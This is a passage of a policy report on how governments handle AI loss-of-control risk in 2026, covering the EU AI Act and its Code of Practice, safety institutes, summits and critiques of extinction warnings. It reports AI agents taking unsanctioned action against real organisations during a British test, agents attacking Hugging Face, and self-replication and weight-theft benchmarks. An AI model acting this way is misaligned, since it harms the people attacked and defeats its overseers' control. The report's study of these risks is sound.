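The accounts are compatible if the leaders expressed general approval of human control and left everything else to officials. Bessent's version is the most specific, and would extend the promise that Biden and Xi made in 2024 from nuclear weapons to other major operations. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the commitment would work. Such a commitment would also do little about loss of control in a company's laboratory, where military commanders don't have to approve the work.

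On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also said that he opposed strong regulations to control and suppress AI and would not allow them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders' approaches as opposites. Even so, Trump's position had shifted somewhat since 24 September, when he did not want to take the subject further. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The leaders' next chance to define the guardrails is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

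## How do the European Union and other countries treat these risks?

The European Union has turned concern about loss of control into law. Companies that offer the most powerful AI models there must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine those that don't. South Korea has a similar but weaker rule. Canada, Japan, India and Australia have relied mainly on research institutes, guidelines and joint declarations.

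### From the extinction warning to the AI Act

In her September 2023 State of the Union speech, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed in May. She proposed an international panel of scientists, modelled on the one for climate change, and urged legislators to finish the AI Act quickly.

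Her warning came too late to explain why the Act has rules for powerful models. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, regulated uses of AI such as recruitment but did not cover general-purpose models. The European Parliament added duties for their makers in June 2023, after ChatGPT became popular and three months before the speech. In November, France, Germany and Italy were still arguing for self-regulation, partly to protect European firms such as Mistral. The speech at most helped the Parliament defend what it had already written.

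*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reprints the EU AI Act's definition of a systemic risk, which has three parts. The risk must come specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models either reach so many people or could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on a model.

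Human extinction would meet all three conditions, but large-scale discrimination could too, so the definition does not commit the EU to a view on existential risk. It mentions the market because the EU's legal powers in this field come mostly from its single market. In the Act's preamble, legislators gave more telling examples, including models that copy themselves or train other models. They took this wording almost unchanged from a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023 under Japan's chairmanship.

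The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can fall under these rules. Technical tests may show that it has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission may decide that it is equivalent to a model that has them. The law presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. A model with 100 billion parameters would exceed the EU threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. GPT-4 had already exceeded it, and Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models of that scale by mid-2025. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

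The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as AI improves. The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so it will match the definition less well over time. Older models will remain above the threshold after they stop being among the most advanced. A smaller model trained on a stronger model's outputs could be more dangerous than some of them but fall below the threshold. In that case, the systemic-risk rules would apply only if the Commission designated it.

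### What the Code of Practice asks about loss of control

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Code of Practice to provide that detail. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

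Developers who sign must always examine four risks: loss of control, large cyber-attacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Samwald and colleagues list possible sources of loss of control, including deception, power-seeking, self-replication and "autonomously creating or improving AI models". An EU regulatory text has therefore included recursive self-improvement since July 2025, less than two years after von der Leyen's speech, while the American government still has no rule on it.

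For each risk, a developer has to imagine how the harm might happen, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must then compare the result with limits it set beforehand. Suppose a company ranks its models by how much AI research they can do unaided, with tiers for tasks that take a person a day, a week and a month. If its newest model can do a week's work, the company must already have described the safeguards it would need for a model that can do a month's work, and estimated when its models will reach that tier. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate what a model can do.

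If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not continue developing, releasing or using the model. It has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and may have to withdraw a model it has already released. This rule is the closest thing to an enforced pause in the official texts discussed so far, and it covers models that a company uses only internally.

Before release, the developer also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. The report must explain how the developer uses the model to build other models, and how it plans to use AI to improve this one over the next six months. Samwald and colleagues also extended the rules on theft to cover theft by the models themselves, by defining "insider threats" to cover both disgruntled employees and an AI model that copies its own weights out of secure storage.

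The Code's main weakness is that each company chooses its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. Two companies could set very different limits for loss of control and both follow the Code. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification, but it has no agreed limit to hold a company to.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its evaluation unit started with only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Britain's AI Security Institute has far more specialists but cannot demand access to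 a model.

Delays to the Act have mostly not affected these provisions. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that in 2026 legislators postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and medical devices, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The part of the Act that deals with loss of control is in force, while large parts of the Commission's 2021 proposal have yet to take effect.

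The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the makers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described that summer's incidents as the first real test of the law. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

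The attack on Hugging Face in July shows why that trial is difficult. The New York Times, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found it unclear how the Act applies to the attack, since the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Companies that signed the Code also accepted duties during development and internal use. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so a promise that goes further may be impossible to enforce.

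Members of the European Parliament were impatient. Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Axel Voss, from von der Leyen's party, told POLITICO that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners were still undecided about tightening the rules, because of the cost if other countries did not follow.

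### Two summits that changed the subject

The summits that began at Bletchley Park lost their focus on extreme risk within two years, and their names reflect the change. Bletchley hosted an AI Safety Summit, Paris hosted an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and New Delhi hosted an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

In Paris, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. JD Vance opened his speech by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, then criticised European regulation. That same week, the Commission said it planned to withdraw its proposed law on liability for harm done by AI. In 2026, Voss still counted the neglect of liability among its failures.

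About 60 countries signed the Paris statement. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but the only risks they promised to keep working on were those to reliable information. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vance objected to excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was too weak on national security risks.

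India wanted the next summit to serve countries that had gained little from AI. Its agenda covered access to computing power, skills, science and AI in more languages. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, signed the final declaration, which called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, largely through voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so it would hardly have signed a declaration that contained obligations.

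### The subject returns in autumn 2026

The summer's incidents brought loss of control back into diplomacy. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal with von der Leyen and leaders or ministers of 18 other countries. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites AI systems that had evaded safeguards and broken into real systems. It asks for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and a possible international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

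Macron hosted another meeting on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models "including during training and internal use", the period that the AI Act covers least clearly. Governments and companies also agreed to share warnings about "AI control incidents".

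The promise is voluntary. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration for lacking enforcement power. The signatories did not agree on common limits on risk. Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

| Text | Words on extreme risk | United States | China |
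|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; problems of control | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | AI that evades oversight, deceives people or copies itself | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | Signed | Signed |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | AI must stay under "human direction, oversight and control" | Did not sign | Did not sign |
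| Paris, November 2026 | Misaligned models, "including loss of control" | Did not sign | Did not sign |

None of the six texts mentions extinction. The Bletchley Declaration is the only one in which the United States and China both acknowledged a problem of control. The governments that have since used stronger language have little authority over the laboratories they worry about, except for Britain and France, which host Google DeepMind and Mistral respectively.

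### Canada

Canada is home to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could cause human extinction, but its 2017 national AI strategy funded researchers and institutes and had little to do with such warnings. A bill to regulate high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025. That summer the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit.

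In March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, co-hosted a workshop for about 30 security officials, researchers and people from industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five scenarios for 2030 that participants worked through. These ranged from a stall in AI progress to a "rogue" superintelligence that nobody can control. In two of them, people control superintelligence but use it for war or tyranny.

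The workshop's central finding was that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Participants' recommendations included preventing anyone in the world from developing either until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable. This proposal is stricter than Gladstone's, and it came from an event that a government helped to organise. It isn't Canadian policy, since the authors speak for themselves and not all participants agreed with them. Canada is at step 3 (study) on the five-step scale, or at step 4 if loss of control is taken to be part of its AI Safety Institute's broad remit, the risks of advanced AI. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed both of the autumn declarations.

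### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate, with no penalties if they refuse. It mentions crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, but not AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. The government said the law was needed because Japan had fallen behind in using and investing in AI. It wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use the technology.

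Japan has gone further in its foreign policy than in its domestic law, which still does not mention these risks. Japanese officials led the G7 talks that produced the language on self-replicating models later used in European law. Japan was absent from the September call when it was published, but it signed the November declaration, which explicitly refers to loss of control. This puts its foreign policy at step 2 (mention).

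South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and resembles the European law more than the Japanese one. Developers of systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and be ready to respond to safety incidents. The Act doesn't mention loss of control, but the mandate of the country's AI Safety Institute includes it. Together, the Act and the mandate put South Korea at step 4, and arguably step 5.

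The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised companies at least a year without fines. Officials want South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and its science ministry plans to fund research towards AGI. South Korea signed neither autumn declaration, though it has stricter domestic rules than most countries that signed one.

### India and Australia

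India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a risk, along with malicious use, bias and threats to national security, and recommend human oversight as a safeguard. But one of their seven principles puts innovation before restraint, and they conclude that India needs no separate AI law at present because existing laws can deal with the risks they foresee. This puts India at step 2, and it joined neither declaration in the autumn.

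Australia moved away from binding rules. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which would also have applied to general-purpose models. It dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025, arguing that existing laws were a sufficient basis and could be adapted where necessary. The plan is mainly about investment, skills and public services, but it also gives A$29.9 million to an AI Safety Institute that will study new capabilities and advise regulators. Nine months later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for mandatory testing before release, which asks more of developers than his own government does.

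### Do countries without frontier developers have reason to plan?

A government with no leading AI company can argue that planning for superintelligence would be wasted effort, since it has no leading laboratory to inspect or executive to summon. On this view, the country will be safe if the United States and China control the danger, and nothing in its national strategy will help if they fail. Spending the money on schools or cyber defence would be sure to bring some benefit.

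The usual reply is that these countries would suffer the harm without having influenced the decisions that caused it. This is a good reason to want influence, but it does not explain how to gain it. Events in 2026 suggest a few ways. The EU has a market that companies don't want to lose. South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Smaller countries can act together, as 20 of them did in September. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend this approach, in which governments outside the leading powers prepare agreements that those powers could join later.

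Each kind of influence has limits. The EU can restrict access to its market, but that gives it little hold over a model that an American laboratory uses only internally. The Netherlands has restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China, but it did so under American pressure, so it is doubtful that it could use the same power against the United States.

Dependence can also make governments more cautious about acting. Wang argues that countries with young AI industries negotiate with foreign AI leaders for capital and technology. A minister who hopes for an American data centre has a reason not to demand inspections, even if the risk worries him. This explains the weak rules in several countries better than a lack of interest in the risk does, since Albanese and Carney both signed warnings while their governments were seeking investment.

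The argument against planning is also too broad, because planning can include more than prevention. A country that cannot stop a dangerous system from being built can still decide who would disconnect its power grid from a compromised network and which foreign laboratory its officials would call. The Hugging Face attack showed why such plans are needed, since European officials had no warning channel and found out when everyone else did.

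## What do national coordinating bodies do about extreme risks?

National coordinating bodies are the offices, councils, committees and institutes that prepare a government's AI policy or coordinate the work of its departments. In most governments, the people who test AI models for danger can't act on the results themselves, and coordinating bodies are supposed to connect them with people who can. These bodies differ greatly in what they can find out and what they can do. Britain's AI Security Institute can find a danger but cannot give a company an order. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced a company to withdraw two models, and the department's own testing centre played no central part in the decision.

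### Who receives a warning, and where it can get lost

Technical institutes test models, so their staff are often the first in government to learn of a dangerous capability. But a company may refuse them access, or a rare behaviour may not appear in the few tests they have time to run. Most institutes are also part of a government department, where a finding may have to go through several layers of officials with other priorities before a minister reads it.

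A central policy office, such as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under Michael Kratsios, drafts strategies and orders and advises the leader. It can turn a warning into instructions for every agency, or undo an earlier government's response to one. Trump's January 2025 order, in Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, told the science adviser and two other White House advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's AI order. Officials may also weigh a warning against economic and diplomatic aims and leave it out of the draft, so it can disappear without anyone rejecting it.

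Advisory councils consist of outsiders who meet part-time. They can be franker than officials, but they usually work slowly and answer only the questions they are given. Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Kratsios co-chairs that council, so it is not fully independent of the policy office it advises. The EU's outside experts have a stronger position because the AI Act lets a scientific panel send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then open an evaluation, but it doesn't have to.

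A committee of ministers can settle disputes between departments and commit them all to a decision. In Britain, a Cabinet committee's decision binds the whole government as if the full Cabinet had made it. The Prime Minister's Office says the AI committee that Burnham announced on 30 November is meant "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so ministers will have to weigh warnings against growth. Burnham will chair it, so ministers should hear a serious warning quickly as long as he stays interested. Outsiders may not learn whether ministers discussed a particular finding, because the government normally keeps committee papers closed for twenty years.

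Burnham also has an AI Taskforce, chaired by former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance, that reports directly to him. Narayan described it in October as leading the wider work on AI's benefits and risks. That is close to the committee's purpose, so each body could assume that the other is dealing with a warning.

The nearest American equivalent to the Cabinet committee is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The force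 reports to Trump and his chief of staff and is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is not on either list, although his department houses the government's AI testers, so the testers have no obvious way to get their findings to the force.

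### What each body can find out and do

| Body | Legal basis | Staff and money | Access to models | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Ministers' decision | Over 100 technical specialists; £240 million in the 2025 spending review | Companies decide | Advises; cannot give orders |
| AI Cabinet Committee (Britain) | Prime minister's decision | Ministers and officials | None of its own | Commits the whole government |
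| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US), renamed in 2026 | Commerce Department's decision | $10 million a year; no permanent head | Companies decide | Advises; cannot give orders |
| White House science office | Statute of 1976 | Policy staff, no laboratory | None of its own | Drafts policy for the president |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Laws and regulations on data and online services | No published budget for AI safety | Companies must pass an assessment before offering many chatbots to the public | Can keep a chatbot off the market |
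| National Development and Reform Commission (China) | Ministry under the cabinet | No published budget for AI safety | None of its own | Guides investment, plans and standards |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of existing institutes | Members' own researchers | Open models and members' own | None |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision of 2024 and the AI Act | 36 people in its evaluation unit at the start of enforcement | Can demand it | Prepares fines and limits on sale for the Commission |

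The EU AI Office is the only body in the table that has both its own testers and a legal right to examine a model for loss of control. Its weakness is its small team. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing, including for loss of control, but contractors cannot decide whether a company's explanation is good enough. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, not an independent regulator, so politicians who have to consider trade will end up deciding any case against a large American company.

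Britain's strengths are the reverse. The institute has enough specialists to test for several kinds of danger at once, and Burnham has offered the specialists' help to other countries. But the institute has to keep the companies' goodwill, and a director who publishes a result that embarrasses a company may wonder whether that company will share its next model.

The American centre has neither the EU's powers nor Britain's resources. ABC News reports that its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Frazier and Rozenshtein urged Congress in May to give more money to the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and OpenAI later asked policymakers to fund the centre better. Unlike the centre, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can act on its own test results. It crash-tests cars, publishes the results,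 sets standards and can order recalls.

China's Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the public market. It also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs, which gives its officials a short formal path for warning him about a risk. But much of the expertise on loss of control is in the association's member institutes, which include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They launched the association around the Paris summit in February 2025, largely to give China a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, and it has no authority over developers.

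### What changed when "safety" left the names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both governments dropped "safety" from the name, but the consequences for work on extreme risk were quite different.

The British institute was founded in 2023 to minimise surprise to Britain and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. It was to study misuse, harm to society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Ministers narrowed this remit when they renamed the institute, and set up a team with the Home Office to study crime.

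The renaming mostly changed how ministers described the institute, which published more on loss of control afterwards. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, which breaks self-replication into smaller tasks, such as obtaining money, copying a model's weights and staying active on a new computer. A model that can do every task may be able to replicate itself, and the test shows which tasks a model still fails without letting it replicate in the wild. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, reported that the best models had a success rate of about 60% on such tasks, up from 5% in 2023. The institute also opened a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. It even continued its work on society, including an experiment with nearly 77,000 people on political persuasion by chatbots.

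The American institute's work also changed. In late 2024 it and the British institute jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results. They examined the models' abilities in biology and hacking, and in writing software and developing AI, which is an early measure of progress towards recursive self-improvement. When Lutnick renamed the American institute in 2025, he told it to concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks and on foreign AI systems, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its best-known report that year, published in September, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and how often they repeated the Chinese government's views.

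The new remit left out loss of control, and the published work shifted from studying what American models might do to reporting faults in Chinese ones. A country still has good reason to test a rival's models, and some of the security tests would also be useful against a rogue system.

The centre then lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns left in April, within a week of his appointment. *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* (张), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites Washington Post sources who said that officials had pushed him out because he used to work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

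By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. That autumn it got its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since an office that is useful to the president may get a larger budget but less freedom to publish.

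The testing may be continuing despite the silence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemical-risk test that Scale AI released in October to help agencies judge models. Some of the government's other work is secret, including the cyber benchmark that Trump ordered in June. Still, outsiders can no longer compare the centre's conclusions with what companies say about their own models. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen Trump's June order and objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

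### From a test to a decision

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 shows how the British system works. The institute was running a routine cyber evaluation to test models' most dangerous capabilities, so the models had access to the open internet and some safety filters were switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, staff had run a cyber security challenge 122 times on several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

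A smaller institute could easily have missed this behaviour. If every run carries the same independent risk, 10 in 122, the chance of seeing nothing in ten runs is

$$\left(1-\frac{10}{122}\right)^{10}\approx 0.43$$

so a team that could afford only ten runs would have had a 43% chance of reporting that all was well. With thirty runs, the chance falls to about 8%. The models probably differed in how often they misbehaved, so these figures are rough, but they show why an institute's budget affects whether there is a warning at all.

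The institute published its account on 4 August. On 7 September Narayan told the Commons that frontier AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own. On 12 October, 76 days after the test that revealed the problem, he announced work on a response plan for serious incidents, with the institute's help. The institute's discovery was probably not the only cause, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that same month and made the problem far more public. No AI law allowed Narayan to order the developers to repair or withdraw the models.

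A warning can get a faster response if it goes directly to a country's leader. In November, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham about recursive self-improvement. The next day he published their letter and announced the Cabinet committee, though he must have been planning the committee already.

If the American centre had made the July discovery, its staff would have told their acting director, who could have told Lutnick. Under the informal arrangement that began later, a White House office would also have heard about it. The National Security Agency would have decided what the result meant for the government's list of dangerous models, because Trump's June order gives it that responsibility. The order requires agencies to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when they design the process, but it does not mention the centre. Agencies finished the order's voluntary framework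 for sharing models in August, but the White House did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not have checked whether anyone had followed it.

In June, the Commerce Department used an obscure export-control directive to make Anthropic take its Mythos and Fable models off the market. It lifted the ban later that month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. 张 writes that the testing centre had no central role in the affair. In July, the White House also left the centre off its list of agencies in Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities.

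Export controls are designed to keep technology away from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to dealing with an AI system that might escape its own developer. They also don't stop the developer from using the model internally. But they took two of the world's most advanced models off the market, and a British minister would need a new law to do the same. Soon afterwards Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an independent standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the one through which American brokers regulate themselves. It would do much the same job as the government had created the centre to do.

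### Does a statute, a technical staff or a leader's attention keep the subject alive?

Some bodies continue working on extreme risk after a change of government and others do not. A statute can help a body survive, since a new leader can close an office with a signature but needs the legislature to repeal a law. It may not keep the body working on extreme risk, however. Congress created the White House science office in 1976 and gave it a legal duty to coordinate federal work on AI in 2020. The office has survived every president since its creation, but the statutes did not require it to study loss of control, and its view of the danger has changed with the president. Under Obama, it advised that superintelligence should have little effect on policy. It later served Biden, who required reports on models that might evade human control. Under Trump, its director rejects global governance of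 AI.

The EU's AI Act requires officials and companies to address systemic risk. Those duties survived the Commission's turn towards competitiveness. This is the best evidence for putting such duties in a statute, but it is a mild test because von der Leyen led the Commission before and after the turn.

In the United States, too, the House science committee approved a bill in June that would put the testing centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill was written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish, but a future director could still drop research on loss of control unless the law named that subject.

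The British institute has never had a statutory basis, so its technical staff better explains its survival. It kept its researchers when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, and again when Burnham became prime minister two years later. Its directors could show Burnham how quickly the models were improving only because the institute had years of test results.

A leader's attention cannot explain this continuity, since the work went on while attention was low. Events and experts seem to have drawn Burnham to the subject. The Straits Times reports that he called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office in July. Attention does explain what happened to the findings, since the institute had published on loss of control for years before a prime minister set up a Cabinet committee.

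The American centre shows the limits of relying on experts. It had specialists too, but the new administration rewrote its remit, and the centre lost two directors in four months. Cyber and chemical testing continued because the administration wanted it. The centre was also much smaller than the British institute, so it is hard to separate the effect of a hostile president from that of a small staff. China does not provide a useful comparison because it has had no change of leader since any of these bodies began working on AI.

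There have been few changes of government to compare, so these conclusions are tentative. A strong technical staff best explains why work on extreme risks continues under leaders who are busy with other things. If a leader opposes the work, a statute that names these risks would probably protect it better than a strong staff would. Of the four governments compared here, only the EU has such a statute.

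## What are the counter-messages, and do they change public opinion?

Critics of warnings that AI could cause human extinction more often argue that the warnings distract from present harms, protect large companies, advertise their products or let China take the lead. Others argue that AI will spread too slowly to overwhelm anybody. Few try to prove that AI could never cause extinction. Americans still became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026, though very few rank it among the issues that matter most to them. It is unclear how much the critics change public opinion, because no published experiment appears to have compared people shown an existential warning, a rebuttal or both.

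### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). The argument is strongest when it concerns scarce resources. Journalists, officials and funders have limited time and money, and if they spend them on a catastrophe that may never happen, they could have less for the people biased software and deepfakes are harming now.

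*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into three steps and questions each one. Talk of extinction would have to coincide with some change, such as more investment in AI, and cause that change, which would then have to draw attention away from present harms. ChatGPT, for example, is a simpler explanation for the rise in both investment and concern about extinction.

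In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely it was to do it within ten years, or how great the impact would be.

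| Effect of reading about existential risk | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
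| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if no headline had any effect, about three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% cut-off by luck.

Only the 0.42-point fall in the second study favours the distraction argument, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. The third study did not reproduce it. Calculated from the published figures, the true change in the third study was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, which would rule out a drop as large as the earlier one. Whatever they had read, participants also rated AI as both more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

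Institutions could still get distracted even if readers don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and cites researchers who think influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible. British ministers dropped bias from the AI Security Institute's remit in 2025, but by then they had also stopped talking about extinction.

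### Do the warnings serve the companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump and formerly his AI "czar", has made this charge most prominently. After Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for slower development in September 2026, Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). "I think this is becoming a panic," he said (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which set off the alarm (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). When Amodei proposed legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), which means that an industry uses the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage.

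The charge makes economic sense because safety tests cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. In a hypothetical case where mandatory testing costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on testing, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half. The large company might gladly accept a rule that drives smaller competitors out of business.

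Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers. Joe Biden's reporting rule and the EU's AI Act both did so with a computing threshold, on the assumption that anyone who can afford an enormous training run can also afford to test the result. The protection weakens as computing gets cheaper and more companies exceed the threshold. Amodei himself has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would restrict whichever company is ahead, possibly Anthropic. But he has also proposed giving the government power to block risky training, which could stop a challenger from overtaking the leader.

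One answer to Sacks's question about permission is that companies lose customers and researchers to rivals if they slow down alone, and risk antitrust suits if they agree to slow down together. A law would remove both problems. It is still fair to ask the question of a company that warns of extreme danger but changes nothing in its own work.

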